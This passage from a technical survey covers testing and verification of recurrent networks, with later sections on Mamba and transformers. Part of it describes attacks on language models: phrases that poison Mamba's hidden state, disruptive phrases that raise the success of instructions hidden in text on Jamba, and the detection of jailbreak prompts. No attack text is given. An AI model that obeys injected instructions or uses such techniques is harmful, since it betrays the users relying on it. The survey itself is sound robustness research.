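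The sizes of the changes also raise doubts about the gradient attack used in the comparison. Its failures had average changes of 0.014 and 0.013 on the two seeds, compared with 0.006 for testRNN. A well-tuned gradient attack should need much smaller changes than random noise. Huang and colleagues' attack probably used large steps or continued past the boundary, so its scores may not be typical of gradient attacks.

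Testers can also make gradient-based search more varied by using more seeds or by targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn. RNN-Test found failures on 348 different images with one test case each, which is more useful variety than many noisy versions of a few images.

Huang and colleagues argue more convincingly that gradient attacks produce unnatural text. They print an altered film review from each method, and the one from their method, testRNN, is easier to read. The gradient-altered sentence "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" also reads unnaturally. However, this difference comes mainly from which replacements each method allows. A gradient-based search could be limited to synonyms, and testRNN's random deletions can produce a readable review with the opposite meaning.

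### Searches that use both

For text, the gap between gradient-based and gradient-free search can be small when both get the same amount of computation. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 ways of searching for text that steers a large language model. A method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as the standard gradient method, although the best gradient method still came first. Similarly, in RNN-Test's language-model experiment, random replacement was close behind FGSM. A search that tries many candidates and keeps the best can succeed even when the candidates are poorly chosen.

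Some newer tools therefore use the gradient for only part of the search. ADAPT looks for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a language model. It replaces words either with the help of the gradient or with words that the model itself considers likely, choosing between the two with equal probability. In runs of about 80 seconds, it outperformed two methods that relied more on the gradient and one that did not use it. Cardoso and colleagues also found that the starting text strongly affected whether a search succeeded, so ADAPT keeps separate groups of candidates. Keeping separate groups is another way to address the problem that makes testRNN's greedy targeted mutation get stuck.

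*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses a similar mixture to alter real sentences. In each round, its tool:

1. calculates the gradient for every possible replacement in each candidate text;
2. makes a shortlist of the 200 most promising pairs of position and replacement;
3. draws 64 mutations at random from the shortlist, favouring positions where the gradient is large;
4. adds 15 random candidates from a wider pool, so that the search does not settle too early.

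This design would suit testRNN's film reviews. The gradient could identify the most influential words, a list of safe synonyms could supply the replacements, and a few random choices could reach words whose gradient is very small because a gate is saturated. The tester would still have to exclude words such as "not" from replacement, because the gradient would rank them first.

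## What do the results show about robustness and safety?

A single test case can prove that a network fails on some input, provided that someone has rerun it and checked that the expected answer is right. Showing that the network seldom fails in practice requires a sample of inputs like those it receives in use. Showing that it never fails within a given distance of a seed requires a proof, because even a small region around one image contains too many inputs to run. testRNN, DeepStellar and RNN-Test find failures, but their adversary rates are much weaker evidence for the other two claims than readers might assume.

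### What 10,000 passes are worth

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from one distribution and the network passes on all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

With 10,000 passes, the limit is about 0.03%, or one failure in 3,300 inputs. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million passes.

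The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the mutator adds faint noise to handwritten digits, 10,000 passes show that the network rarely fails on faintly noisy digits. They don't show how often it fails on smudged or tilted ones.

The tests also have to be independent, and several mutated copies of one seed are not. If a tester makes $m$ tests from each seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two tests from the same seed, then $n$ tests carry about as much information as

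$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
$$

independent ones. In the extreme case, all copies of a seed pass or fail together. Then 10,000 tests from 200 seeds are worth only 200, and a run without failures puts the failure rate below 1.5% instead of 0.03%. In testRNN's main digit experiment, random mutation produced 226 failures from 18 of the 200 seeds. If the tool made 50 tests from each seed and the 18 seeds failed about equally often, $\rho$ was about 0.23 and the 10,000 tests were worth about 800.

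Guided search causes a further problem because the tool chooses each test based on earlier results. testRNN returns failing inputs to its pool and favours inputs that are likely to cause errors, so one failure tends to lead to more, which raises the adversary rate. But targeted mutation can also lower the rate by producing inputs beyond the distance limit, which cannot count as failures. A tester therefore can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low. A long guided search that finds no failures is encouraging, but a tester can't use the formula above to derive a failure rate from it.

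### Why the rate in use is different

The operational profile gives each input $x$ a probability $P(x)$ of occurring in use, while the testing tool generates it with some other probability $Q(x)$. If $\text{fail}(x)$ is 1 when the network fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$
\text{rate in use} = \sum_x P(x)\,\text{fail}(x), \qquad
\text{rate in testing} = \sum_x Q(x)\,\text{fail}(x).
$$

A speech recogniser that fails on 20% of noisy recordings and 0.1% of clear ones would fail about 10% of its tests if half the test recordings were noisy, but only about 0.3% of recordings in use if 1% of those were noisy. A tester who knows the proportion of noisy recordings in testing and in use can correct for the difference, but no correction can account for inputs that the mutator never produces. For example, a film-review network will receive reviews containing sarcasm and new slang, and swapping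 words or replacing them with synonyms rarely creates either.

Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to trigger as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them, from operational testing, which uses typical inputs to measure reliability. They class coverage-guided testing as debug testing and write that only operational testing can give confidence in reliability. They hope that testRNN's failures are more likely to occur in use than those of other tools because they are close to their seeds. But closeness is a weak guide to whether an input will occur in use, since hardly anyone would write a review with two words swapped at random, even though it is very close to the original.

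Ordinary test data are a better guide to how the film-review network will perform in use. The network misclassifies 13.8% of unseen reviews, but only 3.1% of the randomly mutated reviews counted as failures. Using 3.1% as the error rate would understate it by a factor of more than four, because the oracle counts only changed answers.

### Can adversary rates rank networks?

Huang and colleagues also used testRNN to choose the more robust of two networks. For each of four tasks, they generated tests until both networks reached the same temporal coverage, which ranged from 60% for the video task to 95% for the molecule task. They preferred the network with the lower adversary rate and fewer failing seeds.

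| Task | Network | Tests | Adversary rate | Failing seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 5,958 | 6.0% | 176 |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 3,570 | 7.5% | 184 |
| Film reviews | 1 | 5,841 | 3.9% | 138 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 1,575 | 4.7% | 68 |
| Molecules | 1 | 2,936 | 37.1% | 191 |
| Molecules | 2 | 6,727 | 1.0% | 44 |
| Video | 1 | 6,352 | 42.0% | 182 |
| Video | 2 | 6,100 | 25.0% | 90 |

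In testRNN, stopping one network's run earlier can change its adversary rate, because later tests differ from earlier ones. Mutations accumulate, and the tool switches to targeted mutation when coverage stops rising. If the tests were a random sample, running fewer of them would make the rate less precise without biasing it. The number of failing seeds depends even more directly on the number of tests.

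On film reviews, the two measures rank the networks differently. Network 2 has the higher adversary rate but half as many failing seeds, after about a quarter as many tests. Its rate implies about 74 failures, which came from 68 different seeds. Because nearly every failure was on a new seed, the number of failing seeds would probably have kept rising with more tests. The adversary rates don't show which network is more robust either, since a difference of 0.8 percentage points is well within chance (the standard error is about 0.6 points even if all the tests were independent).

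The difference on digits would be statistically significant if the tests were independent. It would not be significant if dependence between tests halved the effective sample size, and in the main digit experiment dependence probably reduced it by much more than half. For molecules and video, both measures favour network 2 by a wide margin, so those rankings are believable.

A fairer comparison would run both networks on the same mutated inputs, with the same number of tests for each seed, and count the seeds on which one network fails and the other doesn't. This is easy with random mutation and a fixed schedule for choosing inputs, because the inputs need not depend on the network. The tester should also report accuracy, because a network that gave every review the same answer would have an adversary rate of zero and rank first.

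### How a verifier covers every nearby input

A verifier calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a region. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) introduced what they believe was the first such method with guarantees for LSTMs. The method finds a distance within which no change to the input can alter the network's answer.

The method is easiest to follow for a plain RNN. At step $t$, the network computes $y_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b$ and then $h_t = \tanh(y_t)$. After the last step, $T$, the score of class $j$ is $F_j = w_j \cdot h_T + b_j$. Each input $x_t$ may move a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ from its original value $x_t^0$. The verifier then works as follows:

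1. Going forwards through the sequence, it calculates a range for each entry of $y_t$ that is sure to contain every value the entry can take.
2. Over each range, it finds one straight line that stays above the tanh curve and another that stays below it.
3. To get an upper limit on $F_j$, it replaces each tanh in the last step with a line: the upper line where the weight on that entry is positive, and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear expression in $x_T$ and the previous hidden state.
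4. It does the same for the step before, and so on back to the first. This leaves $F_j \le c + \sum_t v_t \cdot x_t$, where $c$ and the vectors $v_t$ are known numbers.
5. It finds the largest value this expression can take. For ordinary Euclidean distance, that is

$$
\gamma_j^U = c + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( v_t \cdot x_t^0 + \varepsilon \lVert v_t \rVert_2 \right).
$$

Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower limit, $\gamma_j^L$. If the lower limit for the class the network predicts is above the upper limit for every other class, the prediction is the same for every input in the region. POPQORN tries larger and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ to find the largest one for which this condition holds, called the certified radius.

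Each straight line the verifier uses to bound an activation function adds some error. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate this with a ReLU entry whose input lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The ReLU curve is flat below zero and rises above zero, while the two lines that enclose it both have a slope of 0.69 and are 0.028 apart. The verifier must allow for this gap, even though the network's real output has no such uncertainty.

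In an RNN, this slack passes into the next step, where it widens the ranges, and wider ranges push the lines further apart. As a simplified picture, suppose each step multiplies the existing slack by $a$ and adds new slack $g$. After $T$ steps the total is

$$
g\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}).
$$

With $a = 0.9$, this never exceeds $10g$, but with $a = 1.2$ it reaches about $187g$ after 20 steps. The slack can grow even in a network where real disturbances fade, because the limits combine worst cases that may never occur together. Ko and colleagues found that certified radii generally shrank as sequences of digit data got longer.

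A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that a failure exists. The smallest change that alters the network's answer is larger than the certified radius and no larger than the smallest such change found so far. Ko and colleagues used a gradient attack to find this upper bound, but a tester can use any tool that finds failures. The gap between the certified radius and the upper bound shows how much remains unknown.

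Lin and Hong reduce the slack by splitting a range in two. In their illustrative example, the right class has a lower limit of 0.18 and the closest competing class has an upper limit of 0.21, so the proof fails. They split the range from −0.04 to 0.09 at zero and verify each half separately. ReLU is a straight line on each half, and the limits become 0.23 against 0.19 on one side and 0.27 against 0.17 on the other. Both proofs succeed, and together they cover the whole region. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the tool has to select a few entries that matter most.

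### How large a network can a verifier handle?

LSTMs are harder to verify than plain RNNs because they multiply gates by memory contents. An expression such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ depends on two quantities, so the verifier has to enclose a curved surface between two planes. POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow. Certifying 1,000 samples on 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

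*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster method, implemented in a tool called PROVER. The tool samples points on the surface, uses linear programming to fit the best plane below them, and then shifts the plane down until it lies below the entire surface. It also fits several planes to each surface and learns the mixture that best helps the proof. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the proof required the correct class to score higher than the other even in the worst case. The worst-case lead was −0.11 with a single plane per surface and 0.01 with the learned mixture, so only the mixture proved the result.

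PROVER verified a speech classifier with two LSTM layers of 32 units each and an average of 14.7 steps. It also handled a four-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer that classifies motion-sensor data. The changes to the speech recordings were 70 to 90 decibels below the recording's peak, or between 0.003% and 0.03% of the peak amplitude, which is far quieter than ordinary background noise.

More recent results are still for small networks. Lin and Hong tested plain RNNs with up to 128 hidden units and 45 steps, but their LSTMs had at most 32 units and seven steps. They raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the basic method failed, then tried splitting at that value. For tanh networks reading photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, splitting rescued the following number of proofs out of 50:

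| Steps | 16 hidden units | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 30 |
| 12 | 34 | 15 |
| 24 | 21 | 11 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 |

On an LSTM with eight units, splitting rescued 38 of 49 proofs when the network took two steps and 15 of 50 when it took seven. The table shows how often splitting helped but not how much, because a rescued proof may mean only that the certified radius grew by 0.001. The seven-step LSTMs read a digit image 112 pixels at a time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest radius tested, 0.1 per step, allows an average change of only about two grey levels out of 255 per pixel.

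Verifiers are improving in other ways too. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) is about tighter enclosing shapes, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) is about limits on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Verifiers still need to handle much longer inputs, such as the 500 word positions that testRNN's film-review LSTM reads.

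Lin and Hong verified that the network's answer stays the same, but they did not first discard images that the network misclassified. Some of their certificates may therefore guarantee that a wrong answer is stable.

For text, a radius around a word's embedding may contain no other word, in which case the certificate doesn't cover any word replacement a writer could make. A tester who allows only a fixed list of replacements can sometimes prove robustness by running them all. In a 100-word review with five synonyms for each word, there are 500 ways to replace one word. If the network gets all 500 right, it is proved robust to any single replacement on the list. But testRNN's 5% limit would allow up to five replacements, which makes about 240 billion combinations, so a proof would need a verifier.

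### Does retraining on failures help?

Even without a proof, a tester can use the failures to improve the network by retraining it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that retraining made image classifiers better at resisting the kind of change it used. *RNN-Test* reports one such experiment on its language model. The developers added 82.5 KB of altered text to 5.1 MB of training text and retrained the model. The table gives the model's perplexity, where lower is better.

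| Text | Original model | Retrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.23 | 43.70 | +1.1% |
| Validation | 122.44 | 121.02 | −1.2% |
| Test | 117.53 | 102.75 | −12.6% |

The model should not have seen the validation text or the test text in training, so a real improvement should be about the same size on both. But the improvement on test text is more than ten times as large as on validation text.

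The added examples may have come from the test set. For their main experiments, the developers made altered inputs from the first 25 sentences of the test data by changing one word in each. They do not say where the 82.5 KB used for retraining came from. If it came from test sentences, the retrained model had already seen near-copies of some of the sentences it was tested on.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the fall from 117.53 to 102.75 means that average loss fell by 0.134. Suppose the leaked sentences became as predictable as training text, with a perplexity of about 44, and the rest of the test set improved by the 1.2% seen on validation text. Leaked sentences would then have to make up about an eighth of the test set. The standard test file is about 450 KB, so 82.5 KB of slightly altered test sentences could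 cover up to 18% of it. But if the developers made all the examples from the same 25 sentences, the leak would be far too small to explain the gap. Only the list of source sentences could show how much of the test set leaked.

The validation result, which is the one to rely on, is modest. The figures are averages of five training runs, but *RNN-Test* doesn't report how much the runs varied. The experiment also lacks a control that adds the same amount of randomly altered text, which might reduce overfitting just as well.

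Perplexity on ordinary text measures how well the model predicts, not how robust it is. The developers conclude that retraining improved robustness, but they don't report attacking the retrained model. To show an improvement, they would have to alter sentences that neither the original nor the retrained model had seen, and compare how much each model's performance fell.

### When the oracle is a safety limit

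So far, a failure has meant a changed answer or a worse prediction. In Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, a failure means that the output breaks a physical limit. They tested networks for visual prostheses, which turn a camera image into electrical pulses for the retina or the visual cortex. For electrode $i$, the network sets a pulse frequency $f_i$ (in hertz), a pulse duration $p_i$ (in milliseconds) and an amplitude $a_i$. The oracle checks four limits:

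| Limit | Condition | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse must fit into its cycle | $2p_i \le 1000/f_i$ | same formula | same formula |
| Charge per electrode | $p_i a_i \le \epsilon_1$ | 0.628 μC | 20.4 nC |
| Total current at any moment | $\sum_i a_i \le \epsilon_2$ | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Number of active electrodes | count of $a_i > 0$, at most $\epsilon_3$ | 100 | 30 |

At 100 hertz, for example, a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so each half of the two-part pulse can last at most 5 milliseconds. On the retina, a one-millisecond pulse exceeds the charge limit if its amplitude is above 628 microamperes.

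This oracle avoids most of the difficulties with labels, because the charge limit protects tissue and applies however the image is changed. For the same reason, it matters less whether the mutated image looks natural.

Downing and colleagues tested nine networks, six for the retina and three for the cortex. The search starts from ordinary images, applies changes such as rotation, blur and noise, and keeps an image for further mutation if it raises coverage. They compared five neuron-based coverage metrics, six new metrics and four simple strategies that don't use coverage. The two best metrics, judged by both the number and variety of violations, use the network's output and don't require access to its internal workings. One divides the raw frequencies, durations and amplitudes into intervals and rewards images that reach a new interval. The other does the same for the ratio of each quantity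 to its limit.

The number of violations is a poor measure by itself. One simple strategy, which repeatedly makes small changes to the image that has already caused the most violations, scored so high on violations and so low on variety that Downing and colleagues left it out of their plots.

The original retinal network broke the pulse-timing and charge limits more than 500,000 times in total. It is unclear whether breaches were counted per image or per electrode. If they were counted per electrode, one image could break the two limits up to 450 times, because the retinal array has 225 electrodes, and about 1,100 images could account for the total.

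Penalising long pulses or high frequencies during training reduced the total number of violations, but some penalties made particular kinds more common. The penalty on pulse duration reduced charge violations but increased total-current violations. Penalising both duration and frequency reduced impossible pulses but increased charge violations. The penalty on frequency alone also improved the network's validation loss, from 0.0625 to 0.0537, so reducing violations did not always worsen image quality. For the cortex, two modified networks were less likely than the original to activate too many electrodes, but both still produced unsafe outputs.

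These violations are much stronger evidence about safety than a relabelled film review, but they only prove that unsafe outputs exist. The search is designed to find violations, and half of its runs start from general ImageNet photographs, so the counts do not estimate how often a patient's device would produce one. Not every violation would reach the patient, because devices usually have hardware or firmware that reduces or blocks unsafe pulses. Downing and colleagues ran their tests entirely in simulation. Where such a safeguard works, the tests show how often it would have to change the pulses on the test inputs, altering the image the patient sees.

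A verifier could go further and prove that a limit holds throughout a region. POPQORN already calculates an upper bound $\gamma_j^U$ on each output, so the tester would only have to check whether this bound is below the limit. For a limit on a product of two outputs, such as charge, the verifier would also have to bound that product.

Downing and colleagues do not describe any of their nine networks as recurrent, and each one turns a single image into a single set of pulses. Their results are therefore not evidence about RNNs, though the method would transfer easily. testRNN could keep its mutations and replace its oracle with a check against a stated limit. For a recurrent network that processes video, testers would also need limits across several steps, such as the total charge delivered over one second, because a sequence could be unsafe even if every frame were safe.

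## Do the methods carry over to transformers and newer recurrent models?

Input mutation and oracles carry over to any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Step-wise and temporal coverage need a memory that passes from one step to the next. Newer recurrent models have one, but no published study seems to apply testRNN's or DeepStellar's metrics to them. Transformers store the past differently, and the coverage metrics researchers have tried on them respond barely more to errors than to harmless changes.

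| Part of the method | What it needs | Transformer | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mutation | Inputs | Carries over | Carries over |
| Oracle | Outputs and a rule for judging them | Carries over, but free text is hard to judge | Same |
| Step-wise and temporal coverage | A memory vector at every step | Computable, but with a different meaning | Carries over in principle |
| Changing the weights | Weights | Carries over | Carries over |
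| Changing the memory at one step | A state passed between steps | Nearest equivalent is altering one stored token | Carries over |

### Storing every token or compressing them

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares that token with the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. This is called attention. The store grows with the text, so the model can still look up "not" a thousand tokens later.

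A state-space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. The best-known example is Mamba. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give its update as

$$
h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A).
$$

Mamba computes the positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. The matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so each entry of the old state shrinks by some fraction. Where the entry of $A$ is −1, the update simplifies to

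$$
h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,B_t x_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\Delta_t}.
$$

With $\Delta_t = 0.01$, the state keeps 99% of its contents and adds very little of the new token. With $\Delta_t = 3$, it keeps 5%. The factor $a_t$ therefore acts like an LSTM's forget gate. But an LSTM also has a separate input gate, so it can store a new word without losing old ones. In this model, storing more of the new token always means keeping less of the past.

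Unlike Mamba, the older state-space model S4 uses the same matrices for every token. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives its equations. If $\tilde A$ is the matrix that multiplies the old state, a disturbance $\delta$ becomes $\tilde A^k \delta$ after $k$ tokens, whatever those tokens are. A tester can therefore calculate how long the disturbance lasts within one layer without running any tests. In Mamba, as in an LSTM, how long it lasts depends on the text that follows.

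### Can the coverage metrics be defined?

The definitions need little change for Mamba. The average entry of $\bar A_t$ can replace the average forget gate in boundary coverage, and $h_t$ can replace the LSTM's hidden state in step-wise and temporal coverage. Boundary coverage would be pointless for S4, because the share of the state kept at each step never changes. Both models stack many layers, each with its own state, so a tester would have to pick a few layers or accept a very long list of conditions.

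The raw state may also be a poor thing to measure. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the raw final state of Mamba-130M, a small version of Mamba, learned only to give the most common answer. It also reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the model's representations of different sentences. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 1.4% of their length, so a grid that isn't scaled to such small differences would put nearly every sentence in the same cell. Rescaling could separate the sentences, but this would help only if the differences carry information. Measuring $y_t$ may be better, since $C_t$ determines which parts of the state the model uses at that step.

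For a transformer, the tester can record a layer's output at each token and apply testRNN's formulas to the resulting sequence. But a large change from one token to the next may show only that the two tokens differ. It does not show that the model has forgotten anything, because the earlier token is still stored.

*LeCov* (2024) proposes criteria for language models that take time into account. Its "instant" criteria apply to a single step of generating an answer, for example by recording which neurons are among the $k$ most active in their layer. This is close to RNN-Test's hidden-state coverage. A "frequent" criterion checks whether a neuron has been active more than $r$ times during the whole answer. This count ignores order, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that was active early from one that was active late, a distinction testRNN's temporal coverage was designed to make.

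### Small changes to the input

State-space models clearly lose accuracy under small input changes. Whether they lose more than transformers is much harder to say.

*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a Mamba text classifier fell by an average of 19.8% under changes such as word swaps and insertions. Removing half of the weights with the paper's own method reduced the drop to 16.6%, while a standard removal method increased it to 21.7%. Since two versions of the same model differed by about five points, a gap of that size between a Mamba model and a transformer would be weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

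*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a Mamba model for market data whose squared error rose as follows when the researchers added Gaussian noise to its inputs:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Error | Added error divided by $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00184 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.00227 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.00366 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.01169 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.03253 | 0.12 |

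The last column, calculated from the other two, is nearly constant for small noise, as expected if the output responds roughly linearly. The model therefore got steadily worse rather than collapsing at some threshold. A transformer on the same task was much less sensitive. The study sensibly does not call it more robust, because neither model could predict returns, and a model that ignored its input would be perfectly stable.

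*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It compares models on HellaSwag, a four-choice test, using clean text and five kinds of character-level change. A recurrent model with "fast weights", a memory that it rewrites as it reads, averaged 28.87%, and a transformer averaged 27.73%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither model had much accuracy to lose.

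Measurements inside the models suggest that Mamba is more fragile than the transformer GPT-2. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that small changes to the hidden state affected Mamba's output much more, with an average sensitivity of 75.73, compared with 17.57 for GPT-2. Worst-case amplification averaged 3,522.67 for Mamba and 251.46 for GPT-2. The paper gives the ratio as 25.71, but dividing the averages gives 14. Such comparisons also depend on the scale of the hidden states. If the numbers in Mamba's hidden state are typically a fifth as large as GPT-2's, a change of fixed size is five times as large relative to them.

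Some theory suggests that Mamba can also be robust. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) compares a one-layer Mamba with a one-layer linear transformer, a simplified kind of transformer, when some examples in the prompt are corrupted. The linear transformer needs less training, but Mamba can tolerate more outliers. The gate plausibly explains both this tolerance and the fragility found elsewhere, because a small $\Delta_t$ lets the model skip a bad example, while a large one lets a bad example erase good ones.

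A more stable internal state doesn't necessarily improve a model's predictions, either. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) tested Mamba forecasting models under five disturbances, including noise, spikes and missing blocks of data. A training penalty cut the average violation of a stability condition from 0.02345 to 0.00512 but did not change the forecasting error under disturbance. A tester who monitored only the state would have reported an improvement that users wouldn't see in the forecasts.

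Few studies have examined word replacement, the change most relevant to testRNN's film reviews. Bouri and Saoud believe theirs is the first study of S4's robustness in text classification. They add a training penalty that limits how much each input can affect each output, and report that it improves robustness to synonym attacks by up to 8.8% over earlier defences, across LSTMs, S4 and convolutional networks.

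### Overwriting the state through the text

A tester can disturb a recurrent state directly. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a 1% disturbance took up to 1,382 steps to fade. Le Mercier and colleagues asked whether ordinary input could disturb the state in a similar way. If each token in a short phrase keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the old state, $L$ tokens keep $\rho^L$. Six tokens that each keep half would leave 1.6%.

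The test used 120 abstracts of scientific papers, each with two true-or-false questions. The model read one abstract, a short disruptive phrase, and six unrelated abstracts, then answered the questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means accuracy at chance level, and 1 means every answer was right. Mamba-2.8b has the same size and training data as Pythia-2.8b, a transformer. SmolLM3-3B is a transformer trained to follow instructions, and Jamba is a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers.

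| Model | Score without a phrase | Average score over seven phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba's score fell by 62%. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 62% to 55%, because the score subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing. Five of the seven phrases had a real effect, each lowering accuracy by between 5 and 8 points. Following an instruction to forget does not explain most of the drop, because in a larger set of phrases, one with entirely harmless content lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching phrase about deletion.

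The comparison with transformers is weaker than it looks. In it, Pythia was already performing at chance, so its accuracy had no room to fall, and SmolLM3 had extra training that Mamba lacked. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable instruction-trained Mamba exists and base their argument on the mechanism instead. Jamba's resistance might come from its training or from its few attention layers, which can retrieve information that the Mamba layers have lost. An optimised sequence reduced Jamba to chance, but it did the same to the transformer Pythia.

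They also measured how often models follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a text. Placing a combination of disruptive phrases before the hidden instruction raised the attack's success rate on Jamba from 49% to 74%, but lowered it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama transformer from 27% to 17%. They read this as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models. However, when used alone, the type of phrase that caused most of the damage to Mamba raised the rate by a factor of about 1.46 on both Jamba and the large Llama, so the difference between the two models came from another part of the combination.

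For a tester, the more useful finding may be that the size of one middle layer's output was a much better guide to how damaging a phrase was than how completely the phrase overwrote the first layer's state. Output size had a correlation of −0.97 with the score, while the phrases that overwrote the first layer's state most completely were often less damaging than others. The correlation is based on a handful of phrases, and the researchers picked the layer because it fitted best, but neighbouring layers all had correlations stronger than −0.91.

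### Flipping bits in the weights

DeepMutation++'s static operators change a model's weights, which requires no recurrent state, so they have close counterparts for transformers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) uses a realistic one, a memory fault that flips a stored bit. It flipped 0.03% of the eligible weight bits at random in 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small transformer. The model collapsed in 26 trials (5.2%) and stayed close to normal in most of the others.

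If all the weights in the model's twelve layers were eligible, each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. The model usually kept working despite these flips, but replaying faults from the bad trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause a collapse. DeepMutation++ would discard mutants with these flips because it keeps only mutants that remain accurate. That filter is reasonable for finding fragile inputs, but it would hide the single-bit failures that matter most to someone worried about faulty hardware.

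### LUNA's map of a language model

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea behind DeepStellar's Markov chain to transformers. For every token, it records the outputs of the model's layers, which total 131,072 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama. It then uses either a grid or clustering to build the same kind of map of states and transitions from these outputs.

To detect false answers, LUNA then assigns each state the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it and whose truthfulness is known. It scores a new answer by averaging the values of the states on its path. To detect altered or unusual inputs, it checks whether the path includes improbable transitions.

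Song and colleagues tried 180 settings on three language models. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one (0.5 for guessing).

| Task | Average AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an unusual style | 0.55–0.63 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | 0.59–0.62 | 0.80–0.83 |
| False answers to questions | 0.64–0.67 | 0.69–0.71 |
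| Faulty code | 0.67–0.69 | 0.73–0.90 |
| Faulty summaries of code | 0.66–0.70 | 0.70–0.74 |

The results show some signal, but the averages overstate it because they include only the settings that passed a significance test, between 20% and 64% of them depending on the task. The best figures are the highest of many attempts, and the 0.90 comes from a set of only 164 programming problems. A tester with a new model would have to choose a setting in advance, and should expect a result closer to the average than to the best.

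### Do coverage metrics notice errors?

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that most earlier studies lacked. They measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a transformer classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still got right. The models included BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

Errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless changes did. For example, on Llama-type models, neuron boundary coverage, which counts neurons pushed outside the range seen in training, rose by 0.221 with errors and 0.216 with harmless changes. Several of these differences were statistically significant, but differences this small can't be used to tell whether a given test has failed.

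The metrics were much better at measuring variety. They correctly ranked test sets by how widely the texts were spread in 44 of 56 cases, and by how many classes the sets included in 30 of 33. This agrees with the evidence from image classifiers. But Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens in a text, so the study cannot show whether a metric that took account of token order would have done better.

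*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a far stronger signal. A detector based on neuron activity distinguished normal queries from jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This task is easier because a jailbreak attempt usually differs from a normal query in subject and wording as well as in its effect on the model. If attacks were rare, false alarms would still far outnumber them, as with the mutant-based detector.

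### Mutating prompts

Prompt mutation is input mutation applied to a language model. The tester changes a question in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo, and checks whether the answer changes. When the question has a fixed set of answers, the kind of oracle used in testRNN still works.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added single-character typing errors to 5% of the words in benchmark questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

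| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with errors | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 47% |
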